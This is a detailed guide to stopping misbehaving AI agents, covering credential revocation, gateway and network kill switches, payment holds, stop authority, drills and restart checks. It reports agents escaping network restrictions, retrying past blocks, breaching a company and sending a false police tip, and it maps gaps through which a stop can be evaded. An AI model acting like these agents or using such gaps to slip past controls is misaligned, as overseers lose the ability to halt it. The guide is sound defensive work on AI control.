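Disabling the authorization server may affect other agents. In October, Okta added a way to put several MCP servers behind one authorization server, according to Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes*. If the finance and calendar servers share one, disabling it to stop a payment would also prevent agents from getting new tokens for the calendar. The company can avoid this by giving the finance server its own authorization server.

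Deactivating an agent's record doesn't change its credentials or user sign-on settings, according to Okta's guide to status types. Okta uses public keys to verify the agent's identity, and an administrator can deactivate one only if the agent has at least two. If someone steals the private half of an agent's only key pair, they might be able to use it again once an administrator reactivates the agent. Before reactivating it, the administrator should add a new key and deactivate the old one.

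Other Okta documents describe a more complete cutoff than this procedure provides. Okta's *AI agents*, a page for developers, describes an inactive agent as unable to authenticate or connect to resources. In March 2026 Okta announced that Universal Logout, a feature that signs users out of several applications at once, could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. An operator should follow the support instructions, which are more specific about existing tokens, and revoke those tokens separately.

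Universal Logout also depends on each application. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* explains that applications manage the tokens they issue. If the finance system issued the agent a token, revoking Okta's tokens may leave that token working.

Stopping an agent that runs with an employee's rights also requires clearing that employee's sessions. Okta's *Configure Universal Logout* describes how an administrator can do this. Clearing the sessions also revokes the access and refresh tokens that Okta issued to the employee. If the procurement agent runs as the accounts payable manager, this signs the manager out as well.

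At its September conference, Okta presented plans for a broader kill switch that would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*. Releasebot's list, last updated on November 19, includes session revocation in a new product for agents that serve a company's customers, but not the broader kill switch for internal agents. Until Okta releases that switch, administrators have to revoke existing tokens themselves.

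The procedure also doesn't start automatically when an agent misbehaves. If administrators need a fast response, Okta advises them to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

In Microsoft Entra, an administrator can stop agents from getting tokens by disabling one agent's identity or by using a Conditional Access policy to block a broad category of agents. Microsoft recommends running the policy in report-only mode first to see what it would block. A company could prepare an emergency policy this way and turn it on when needed. Both methods block new tokens, so the operator has to test separately how long existing ones last.

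### Revoking by type at GitHub

One system may accept many kinds of credentials, each with its own lifetime and its own way of cancelling it. Suppose the procurement agent keeps its invoice-matching rules in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. GitHub lists the credentials that could reach it, including these:

| Credential | Lifetime | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Long-lived | Its owner deletes it, or an administrator revokes its single sign-on (SSO) authorization |
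| User token for a GitHub App | 8 hours by default | The user revokes the app's authorization, or the organisation suspends or uninstalls the app |
| Refresh token for a GitHub App | 6 months | The user revokes the app's authorization |
| Installation token, which an app uses as itself | 1 hour | The app's owner revokes it, or the organisation uninstalls the app |
| User's SSH key | Long-lived | Its owner deletes it, or an administrator revokes its SSO authorization |
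| Deploy key, for one repository | Long-lived | A repository administrator deletes it |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for one automated job | Until the job ends | Nobody can revoke it by hand; disabling GitHub Actions prevents new ones |

Before August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls cancelled all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators could cancel just one type. For example, they could cancel every personal access token and leave employees' SSH keys working.

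Choosing what to revoke matters because revoking everything is so disruptive. GitHub warns that actions against all members are likely to break automated work and that restoring the original state could take months.

GitHub administrators can revoke SSO authorizations, which stops user credentials from accessing organisations that require single sign-on but leaves those credentials working elsewhere. If the company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, administrators can instead delete the keys and tokens completely. Deletion runs in batches, so some credentials work longer than others. It can also delete replacements created before it finishes, so it is safer to wait until then to issue new ones.

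Neither action cancels installation tokens, deploy keys or `GITHUB_TOKEN`. An agent that runs as a GitHub App has its own identity and uses installation tokens. If the procurement agent is set up this way, an administrator could delete every employee's tokens without stopping it. The administrator should suspend or uninstall the agent's app instead.

A credential can also be used to create others. When an organisation's owner revokes a fine-grained personal access token (a newer type with narrower permissions), any SSH keys created with it keep working. The operator has to look for those keys in the logs and delete them too.

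Anyone who finds a personal access token in a log or chat can report it through GitHub's revocation service without signing in. They need only the token, so a security reviewer can cancel it without waiting for its owner or an administrator.

### Users' own keys and direct connections

Controls with similar names can cancel different credentials. Buildkite, a service that automates building and testing software, has two emergency controls. Buildkite's *Require SSO sign-in again for your organization* explains that one ends sign-in sessions but leaves OAuth tokens working, including those that agents use through remote MCP. An administrator could use it to sign out every employee who uses single sign-on without stopping any agents.

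Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes the other control, which cancels existing OAuth access and refresh tokens in the background. It doesn't cancel users' personal API tokens, browser sessions, or OAuth tokens without refresh tokens. It also doesn't block new authorizations, so an agent could reconnect if an employee approved its request. To prevent this, the administrator would have to block the connector first.

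The local invoice scanner's API key leaves a similar gap in the procurement example. If the key stayed active, a script could use it to reach the finance system directly even after an administrator had disabled all five sub-agents. Only the finance-system owner could cancel the key, and someone would first have to know it existed.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a website chat tool from the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that the theft from Salesforce ran from as early as August 8 until at least August 18. Google researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

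The attackers didn't need employees' passwords or sign-in codes, because each customer had already authorised Drift. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This cut off the connector for every customer at once, so none had to find and cancel its own tokens. It also interrupted service for customers whose data the attackers hadn't taken, but leaving the tokens active would have been riskier.

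Drift was also connected to other systems. On August 28, Google reported that the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email connector to read messages in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on August 9. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift.

Revoking access couldn't recover the stolen data, some of which contained further credentials. The attackers searched it for passwords and for access keys to Amazon Web Services and Snowflake, a data storage service. Each customer had to find these credentials in its own records and replace them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data and replaced them all.

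If a procurement agent uses a vendor's finance connector, the operator should know how to disable the connector without waiting for the vendor, and which other systems the vendor can reach. After a theft, the operator should also check whether any records the connector could read contain credentials, such as a bank password in an old support ticket.

### Blocking at the gateway

Blocking an agent's calls at a gateway works even if its tokens are still valid. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells an Agent Kill Switch that lets an administrator choose how much to stop, as MuleSoft explains. For the procurement agent, the choices might look like this:

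| What to stop | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single call that went wrong | The rest of the payment run |
| One session | Friday's payment run | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent | The payment sub-agent | The other four sub-agents |
| One tenant, a separate area of the platform | Every agent in the company's area | Agents in other tenants |

If the clerk notices a payment to the wrong account, it is probably too late to stop that request, and later payments may have the same fault. Stopping the session is a better first step because it leaves unrelated work running. If the agent makes the same mistake in another session, the administrator can stop the whole agent. Stopping the tenant makes sense if an attacker may control several agents or if nobody knows which agent is responsible.

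MuleSoft says an administrator can reverse a stop with one Restore command, which returns the agent to its previous state. It argues that people are more willing to act on a suspicion when recovering from a false alarm takes only seconds. However, invoices in a payment run can change while the agent is stopped. If a clerk cancels invoice 4471 during that time, the restored agent could continue from an old plan that includes paying it, so the finance system has to check the invoice again before accepting the payment.

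The stop applies at all of MuleSoft's Model Proxies, the gateways between agents and models. MuleSoft says other agents in the network also refuse the stopped agent's requests. But a gateway can't block traffic that doesn't pass through it, such as calls a script makes directly with the scanner's key.

Okta's Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, reduces this risk by keeping the credentials for company systems away from the agent. An agent that never holds the finance credential can't use it to go around the gateway. The gateway checks each call and obtains a short-lived credential for it. According to Okta (2026), administrators can revoke an agent's access at the gateway and block new connections without replacing credentials or interrupting other agents. The operator should still test whether the gateway closes connections that are already open.

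### Blocking at the network

The company can stop direct connections by blocking network traffic from the machines that run the agent. This works even for credentials nobody has listed, because a script on one of those machines can't reach the finance system, whichever key it uses. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

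Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the administrator may also have to close existing ones. The block should leave a way to collect logs and send commands to the machines, or the operator won't be able to see which processes are still running.

An agent's traffic may never pass through the company firewall if the agent runs on a vendor's servers and calls a finance system in another company's cloud. The finance system then has to block either the agent's account or connections from the vendor's network addresses. Blocking the addresses is less precise, because other customers' agents and harmless tools may share them.

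The most reliable arrangement is for the finance system to accept agent traffic only from the gateway. A copied token or forgotten key then doesn't work from anywhere else, and one block at the gateway closes every route. But a fault at the gateway also stops all agents from reaching the finance system. For payments this is usually acceptable, as long as employees can still sign in and pay urgent invoices themselves.

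### How many calls get through

The number of calls an agent can make after trouble begins is

*calls = call rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)*.

The time to detect and decide depends mostly on monitoring and people, while the time a stop takes to work depends on the controls described here. An agent making 100 calls a minute can make about 58 more (100 × 35/60) if the stop takes 35 seconds, as it can with Control Room. It can make up to 6,000 (100 × 60) if its tokens stay valid for an hour and it keeps running.

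If only the payment sub-agent still has a valid token, it would make 1,200 calls in that hour at 20 calls a minute. A rate limit also reduces the total. For example, a limit of two payments a minute would allow about one payment in 35 seconds.

The operator should calculate the last term separately for each route to a company system, because blocking calls quickly on one route doesn't block them on the others. If the gateway blocks calls within a second but the scanner can still use its key to call the system directly, nothing limits how long those direct calls can continue.

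The formula counts calls, but calls differ in how much harm they can do. Reading the same invoice 6,000 times may do little damage, while a single call could change the bank details of the company's largest vendor. The formula also leaves out work that earlier calls have already started.

### A payment already on its way

Suppose the payment sub-agent releases $3,200 for invoice 4471 to the wrong account, and the clerk then stops the sub-agent. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. The company has to find out whether the payment is still pending.

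Cancelling prevents an action from taking effect. Reversing undoes an action that has already taken effect, such as by restoring an invoice's original amount. Compensating means taking a new action to make up for one that nobody can undo, such as asking a vendor to return money. What the company can do depends on where the payment is:

| Where the payment is | What the company can try |
|---|---|
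| In the agent's queue | Cancel it by removing it from the queue |
| On hold in the finance system | Cancel it before the hold ends |
| At the bank, but not yet processed | Ask the bank to cancel it |
| In the recipient's account | Request a reversal if the payment system allows one |
| Withdrawn by the recipient | Compensate by seeking repayment, an insurance payout or a credit on a later invoice |

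Payments can't always be reversed. In the United States, a company can ask to reverse an ordinary electronic bank payment made through the ACH network for a few kinds of error, including a wrong recipient or amount. It must do so within five banking days after the payment settles, and the money may already be gone. Instant payments are generally final, so the company can only ask for the money back.

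A stopped agent no longer has access, so a person or another program needs a separate credential to cancel payments. The clerk should leave the invoice marked as disputed until the bank confirms what happened. If the clerk marks it as unpaid too early, another payment run could pay it again while the first payment is still on its way.

### Delaying execution

With a 30-minute hold on small payments, a payment that the agent releases at 9:50 goes to the bank at 10:20. A clerk who notices the mistake at 10:12 has eight minutes to cancel that payment, but is too late to cancel one released at 9:40, which went to the bank at 10:10.

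The hold has to last longer than the time it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and cancel the payment. If this usually takes 45 minutes, a 30-minute hold will release many wrong payments before anyone can cancel them. The company can lengthen the hold for new vendors and recently changed accounts, where mistakes are more likely, and keep it short for others.

The finance system also needs a rule for payments that are still on hold when someone stops the agent. If it sends them automatically when the hold ends, the clerk has to cancel each one before then. The system should check the job's status before sending a payment, as the worker that sends queued payments does, and keep payments from a stopped job on hold until a person reviews them. Some legitimate payments will be late as a result.

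### Unique request numbers

A stop can also leave the company unsure whether a payment went through. The payment sub-agent might send a request and lose its connection before the finance system replies. If someone sends the request again, the company could pay twice. To prevent this, each payment needs a unique request number:

```
request   PAY-4471-01
invoice   4471
account   30917722
amount    3200.00 USD
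```

When the finance system first receives the number, it records the number and processes the payment. If the same request arrives again, the system returns the original result without paying again. If the number arrives with a different account or amount, the system refuses the request, because the change may be a mistake or an attack.

Each payment needs its own number, which must stay the same for every attempt. If the harness creates a new number for each retry, the finance system will treat each retry as a new payment. The harness should therefore save the number before sending the request, so that a crash or forced stop doesn't erase it.

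The finance system also has to keep the numbers long enough to recognize a late retry. Stripe, a payment company, may delete them after 24 hours. If an operator stopped a run on Friday and retried a payment on Monday, such a service might treat the retry as a new payment. The operator should look up the original payment before retrying it.

These numbers prevent duplicate payments but don't show whether a payment is correct. A payment to the wrong account still goes through once if it has its own valid number. The number helps the clerk find that payment in the finance system's records and, if the finance system passes the number on, at the bank.

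### Replaying calls after a stop

To test the stop, an engineer working on a test system saves a copy of every credential the agent can use and chooses a harmless call for each. The engineer makes each call to confirm that the credential works, then stops the agent and repeats the calls without the model.

| Old credential | Harmless call | Expected result after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mail sub-agent's access token | Read a test message | Refused |
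| Matching sub-agent's access token | Read invoice 4471 | Refused |
| Vendor-query sub-agent's access token | Send a message to a test address | Refused |
| Correction sub-agent's access token | Save a test invoice without changing it | Refused |
| Payment sub-agent's access token | Read the payment batch | Refused |
| Any refresh token | Request a new access token | Refused |
| Agent's own key or password | Request a new access token | Refused |
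| Harness's key for the model provider | Request a one-word reply | Refused |
| Local invoice scanner's old API key | Read invoice 4471 | Refused, even before the stop |

The finance MCP server's own token may have to stay valid because other agents use that server. The engineer should check that the server refuses the stopped agent's calls and that the agent has no copy of the token.

The engineer makes each call through the gateway and then directly to the company system. If only the gateway rejects the call, the credential still works for anyone who can reach the system another way. If the direct call is also rejected, repeating it from a machine outside the agent's network shows whether the rejection depends on a local firewall.

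If a call succeeds, the engineer repeats it every five seconds until the system refuses it. The formula uses the time from the stop order to the last successful call as the time for the stop to take effect. A credential fails the test if it should expire after ten minutes but still works after 11. A token that the operator revoked separately also fails if it works until its normal expiry.

An unrelated agent's credential should keep working throughout, to show that a general outage didn't cause the old credentials to fail. Afterwards, the engineer deletes the saved copies and checks the finance system's logs for each replayed call. If a successful call is missing, the operator couldn't rely on the logs to find what a real agent did after a stop.

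## Ordering, rehearsing and recovering from a stop

A stop takes effect only after a person or a monitor orders it. Operators can buy software that speeds up detection and enforcement, but the time to decide depends mostly on whether somebody has the authority to order a stop and is willing to use it. Operators can shorten that time by agreeing beforehand who may stop the agent and on what evidence, and by practising the procedure.

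### OpenAI's delay in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training on an offline search task got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Staff acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop they expected did not happen. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

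The monitoring had worked and staff were able to end the run, so the long delay happened because no one decided to end it sooner. A delay of that length would have allowed 15,000 calls at the procurement agent's rate, on top of up to 1,500 before the alert.

An automatic stop can make such a delay more likely, because the person who sees the alert may assume the software has already acted. The alert should therefore show whether the job is still running. It should keep sounding after someone acknowledges it, until the job stops or someone records a reason to let it continue.

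People can also misjudge the evidence. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, on-call staff had decided that an evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, explains that the safety, security and research teams are paged when a critical security boundary has likely been violated. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Applied to the September alert, this rule would have ended the procurement agent's run two hours earlier, and the agent would have made 3,000 calls after the alert instead of 15,000.

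The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a pause, so nobody has to prove that something is wrong. But it addresses three teams at once, and each could wait for another to act. An operator who adopts the rule should name one person to act. Payments also need a shorter limit than 30 minutes. With a three-minute limit, the procurement agent could make 300 calls before someone had to stop it.

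OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, if the procurement agent's model use cost $1,000 a month, monitoring would add about $200.

### Who may order a stop

The person who notices a problem is often a clerk, and the people with administrative rights may be in a meeting or asleep. The table therefore lets the clerk stop a payment run but reserves larger stops for people who can judge their effects.

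| What stops | Who may order it | Sufficient evidence | At night or during an absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment that is still on hold | Any accounts payable clerk | A doubt about the payee or amount | The on-call engineer |
| One job, such as Friday's payment run | Any accounts payable clerk | One wrong payment, or an alert that nobody clears within three minutes while the job is running | The on-call engineer |
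| The procurement agent, its sub-agents and its schedule | The platform administrator or the security reviewer | The same fault in a second job, any call after a stop, or a failed monitor | The on-call engineer |
| Every agent that uses the finance connector | The finance-system owner or the security reviewer | A stolen credential, or wrong payments by more than one agent | The on-call security manager |
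| All the company's agents | The head of security | Signs that an attacker controls the gateway or the identity provider | A named deputy with the same authority |

The accounts payable manager can order a stop, as any clerk can, but can't overrule one, because the manager is responsible for paying suppliers on time and so has a reason to hope an alert is false. Nobody who stops a job in good faith should be criticized if the alarm turns out to be false, or the next person will wait until they are certain before stopping a job.

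A deputy needs working permissions as well as a place on the rota. Companies often discover during an emergency that the deputy's account can view the gateway but not change a job's status. The deputy should also have a way to sign in when the identity provider is down, since they may need to stop an agent during the outage.

The operator has to work out the effects of each stop in advance. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends building a decision tree for each AI system that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For the finance connector, the tree might note that employees can pay urgent invoices by hand for two days. Without this work, people tend to stop too much or too little. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company that can't determine the scope of an incident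 may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

Larger companies may already assign such duties through a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a RACI matrix for security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, and sample playbooks for incidents such as prompt injection. For a stop order, the matrix should list nobody as consulted, because consultation takes time.

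### Automatic, manual and mixed triggers

A monitor can stop the agent itself, alert a person who decides whether to stop it, or pause the agent until a person decides. Suppose a monitor on the procurement agent raises 20 alerts a month, of which one is real. A person needs ten minutes to judge an alert, and restarting the agent after a full stop takes an hour.

| Trigger | What happens after an alert | Calls after the real alert | Working time lost to 19 false alarms |
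|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The monitor ends the job, and staff restart it if the alarm was false | At most 5 already in progress | 19 hours |
| Manual | The agent continues while a person investigates | 1,000 | None |
| Mixed | The monitor pauses the job, and a person resumes or ends it | At most 5 already in progress | 3 hours 10 minutes |

The mixed trigger is best for the procurement agent because it is as fast as the automatic one and wastes much less time. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions works this way, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that users can inspect the model's actions and the monitor's interventions before they decide.

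Whether an automatic pause is worth its false alarms depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Pausing costs less on average than waiting if

*p > C ÷ (H + C)*

where *p* is the share of alerts that are real, *H* is the harm that a pause prevents and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. If a pause prevents one wrong payment of $3,200 and a false alarm costs $30 in staff time, the pause is worthwhile when more than about 0.9% of alerts are real. In the example, 5% are. For an agent that takes customers' calls, a false alarm might cost $500 in lost sales and a real one might do $200 of harm. At least 71% of alerts would then have to be real, so a manual trigger would suit that agent better.

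The operator can change *p* by adjusting the monitor. According to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad rules produce so many false alarms that staff tire of them. A company can use broad rules for payments and narrow ones for reading invoices.

Participants at a US government workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The procurement agent's gateway should therefore pause a job automatically if the agent tries to change bank details, uses a credential from an unexpected machine or touches the monitor's settings.

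A failed monitor raises no alerts, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that all is well. The monitor can send the gateway a signal every ten seconds, and the gateway can pause the job after three missed signals. The agent could make about 50 calls in those 30 seconds. If nobody responds to a pause, the job should stay paused. On a 2 a.m. run, this means paying some suppliers late, which is better than letting an unattended agent resume by default.

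### Redirecting an agent before halting it

Some problems may not need a halt. An agent that has misunderstood its task can sometimes finish the job correctly if someone blocks the wrong action and explains why. For example, if the procurement agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription during Friday's run, halting it leaves a half-finished batch that a clerk has to sort out. Refusing the renewal and telling the agent to continue with the approved invoices takes almost no effort.

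Most of the published support for this approach comes from vendors. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks a risky action and lets the agent continue. Anthropic reports longer uninterrupted runs with it, which is evidence of convenience but not that redirected agents cause less harm than halted ones.

Redirecting may fail because it relies on the model to follow an instruction when its behaviour is already in doubt. In OpenAI's September incident, the company's controls blocked the agent's first attempt to reach the outside service, but the agent kept trying. An agent under an attacker's control may also use the explanation to work out which action to try next.

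The procurement agent's operator could allow one redirection per job if the gateway has already blocked the action, nothing harmful has taken effect, and the agent has not tried to get around a control. A second attempt at any forbidden action should pause the job. A payment to the wrong account rules out redirection, because nobody yet knows what else the agent has done.

### The ten federal practices

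On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) issued joint advice on agent incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CISA and the NSA also contributed to the six-agency guidance of May. The NSA includes the new document in its list of guidance.

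The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they note that the practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The table summarises the practices as described by lawyers in the National Law Review and gives an equivalent for the procurement agent.

| Practice | Advice | For the procurement agent |
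|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit access and network connections, and build ways to stop agents quickly | Narrow tokens, a gateway and a tested stop |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Assess risks, score severity and hold drills | The table of authority and the drill below |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host and network | Also watch the finance system's own log |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and attack the monitors as a test | Separate accounts for the monitor |
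| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, including refused actions | Keep refused payments as well as completed ones |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agent automatically, pause similar ones and revoke credentials | Stop the job, then check other agents on the same connector |
| 7. Recovery | Verify containment before restarting | The restart checks below |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised | Tell a vendor whose records the agent exposed |
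| 9. Government | Meet reporting duties, then share further details voluntarily | Ask a lawyer which duties apply |
| 10. The public | Share information where appropriate | Publish lessons without vendors' details |

The agencies' central term, "SI control incident", refers to an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls an operator uses to set the task's limits or keep people in charge. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

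If the procurement agent renews the document-signing subscription on its own initiative, breaking a rule about new commitments, that could be a control incident. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If an instruction hidden in a vendor's email leads the agent to pay a false account, that is an ordinary security incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. The distinction helps investigators, since a planted instruction calls for better filtering and narrower access, while an uninstructed action raises doubts about the agent itself. The clerk at 10:12 can see a wrong payment but not its cause, and so should order the same stop either way.

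The agencies want shutdown policies to also cover control failures and monitors that break or are tampered with, The Vanguard USA reports. Whether to pause similar agents depends on the severity of the incident, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*. Participants at the May workshop warned that isolating one host may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

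Evidence can disappear during a stop. Deleting a container also deletes the scripts the agent wrote in it, so the administrator should end the processes and copy the disk before removing anything. The agencies recommend keeping model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and records of the agent's reasoning, to the extent that investigators need them. A company that rents its model usually has neither. SC Media lists what it can collect:

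- the prompt and the documents the agent read
- the tools available to the agent
- a log of its actions, with the arguments and results
- a record of who gave it authority
- its outputs and the work they set off in other systems
- a copy of its configuration

Investigators can use these records to reconstruct what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. SC Media advises against relying on a model's summary of its own reasoning, because nobody can verify that the summary matches the computation. The configuration for the procurement agent should include the model's version, the tool descriptions and the policy in force on the day.

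### Identity and the federal practices

Critics from the security industry disagree about how well the practices cover credentials. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but not identities, OAuth grants or API tokens. A deployed agent acts through those credentials, and company systems record their use. Those records are independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them.

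Under the practices, an AI developer should revoke only the credentials it controls, so if a vendor's agent misbehaves in a customer's finance system, the customer has to cancel the agent's access there.

The objection is right about monitoring, but the agencies did not ignore credentials. The practices recommend least privilege and revoking any credentials an agent has accessed. They also refer to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, considers identity the strongest part of the document, although the word seldom appears in it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises that argument from an article BeyondTrust sponsored. Both companies benefit if customers worry about credentials, but anyone can check the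 gap in the list of monitoring layers.

An operator can fill the gap by sending the identity provider's and the finance system's logs to the same place as the agent's own. The operator also has to keep the logs long enough. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one. A company that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence in the Google case by the time it heard about the breach. Keeping logs for six months would have covered all three cases. US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes as a useful baseline outside government too.

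### The NCSC's advice on emergency shutdown

The UK's NCSC had addressed operators more directly in its interim advice of August 2026. According to DIGIT, the advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which agents run. That includes a company that hosts its own procurement agent. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that the centre wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

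According to Infosecurity Magazine, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately. The NCSC suggests doing this with network and model cut-offs, which work from outside the agent. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because agents may bypass them. A stop button inside the harness would not satisfy this advice by itself.

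The NCSC wants the agent's logs to feed into the company's normal security monitoring and incident response, so that a team already on duty at night can receive the procurement agent's alerts. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's joint guidance with international partners also insists that a person be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives. The NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the operator can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

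The advice is brief and gives no time limits, so the operator has to set its own and find out whether its staff can meet them.

### A timed drill

A company can start with a discussion. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-play sessions in which participants face decisions about a fictional AI system. For the procurement agent, the facilitator might announce that the platform administrator is on a flight, a supplier is threatening to withhold a delivery, and the monitor has raised an alert. Such a session shows whether people agree on who decides, but not whether the stop works.

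The full drill uses a test copy of the finance system. An engineer sends a payment to a wrong account and secretly disables the automatic pause to simulate the way OpenAI's failed. The staff in this example are invented.

| Step | Person | Time limit after the alert | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alert | Tom Hadley, accounts payable clerk | 1 minute | His name and the time in the alert log |
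| Check whether the job is still running | Tom Hadley | 2 minutes | The time of the latest model output, from the gateway's log |
| Stop job 7718 | Tom Hadley | 3 minutes | The gateway shows the job as stopped and refuses its next request |
| Trace the agent's credentials and the employee it acted for | Martin Weiss, security reviewer | 5 minutes | A complete list, from the employee to each sub-agent |
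| Block new jobs and end the containers | Joan Pike, platform administrator | 6 minutes | No process from the job is left, and a test registration fails |
| Cancel the agent's credentials | Martin Weiss | 8 minutes | The finance system refuses a replayed call |
| Hold unsent payments and list those already sent | Karin Lund, finance-system owner | 10 minutes | The list matches the finance system's log |
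| Confirm the halt | Martin Weiss | 15 minutes | The finance system's log shows no call by the agent for five minutes |

All the time limits start at the alert, so a late step leaves less time for the next. If Hadley doesn't acknowledge the alert within a minute, it goes to his deputy. If nobody has stopped the job or cleared the alert after three minutes, Pike receives it and stops the job without investigating further.

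In Hadley's three minutes, the agents could make up to 300 calls. A script that already has the payment sub-agent's token could keep making calls until Weiss cancels it. At the sub-agent's usual rate of 20 calls a minute, that would be 160 calls in eight minutes. If the automatic pause had worked within ten seconds, all the agents together would have made about 17 calls.

Weiss has two minutes to trace the credentials because that is the limit in a test SC Media proposes. To pass, a company must identify the whole chain of delegation behind any credential in use, from the responsible person to the acting agent, within that time. If the search takes longer, staff may disable the wrong account while the agent keeps working.

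A stop with no log entry to prove it counts as a failure, even if the agent stopped in time, because nobody can tell whether Hadley stopped the job or it had already crashed.

The company should repeat the drill at 2 a.m. with the deputies. It should also run the drill once with a harmless alert, to see whether staff can clear a false alarm without stopping everything. In another run, the accounts payable manager asks Hadley to wait until the suppliers are paid, and Hadley passes if he stops the job anyway.

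Four drills a year would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever a named person leaves or the gateway changes. The operator should use the slowest result, not the average, to estimate how many calls could get through, because a real incident may well happen under poor conditions.

### What to check before restarting

Restarting should require more evidence than stopping, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. After the September incident, for example, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further with simulated attacks. This was the second such pause in less than three months, so the improvements before the first restart had not been enough (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI also decided not to resume training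 the model involved, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

The list below adapts the federal practices and the TechRadar article's advice to the procurement agent.

| Check | Proof before restart |
|---|---|
| Cause | A written account of what the agent did and which input or fault led to it |
| Unfinished work | Every payment in the stopped batch has a status: paid, cancelled or on hold |
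| Leftovers | No new app authorisations, scheduled jobs, scripts or notes to other agents |
| Changed records | A person has reviewed every record the agent edited during the job |
| Credentials | The old ones fail, and the new ones have an owner, a scope and an expiry |
| Software | The harness, containers and tool settings come from versions that someone has verified |
| Controls | The monitor, logs, network limits, permissions and stop all pass a fresh test |
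| Repeat of the incident | The new controls catch the same sequence of calls |
| Similar agents | Other agents with the same tools or settings don't have the fault |
| Decision | A senior manager accepts the remaining risk in writing |

Instructions that the agent wrote into company systems before it was stopped are easy to miss. It may have left a note in a ticket such as "pay remaining invoices to the new account", and the restarted agent, or another one, could read the note and follow it. Rebuilding the software doesn't remove such notes, so someone has to search the records the agent could edit.

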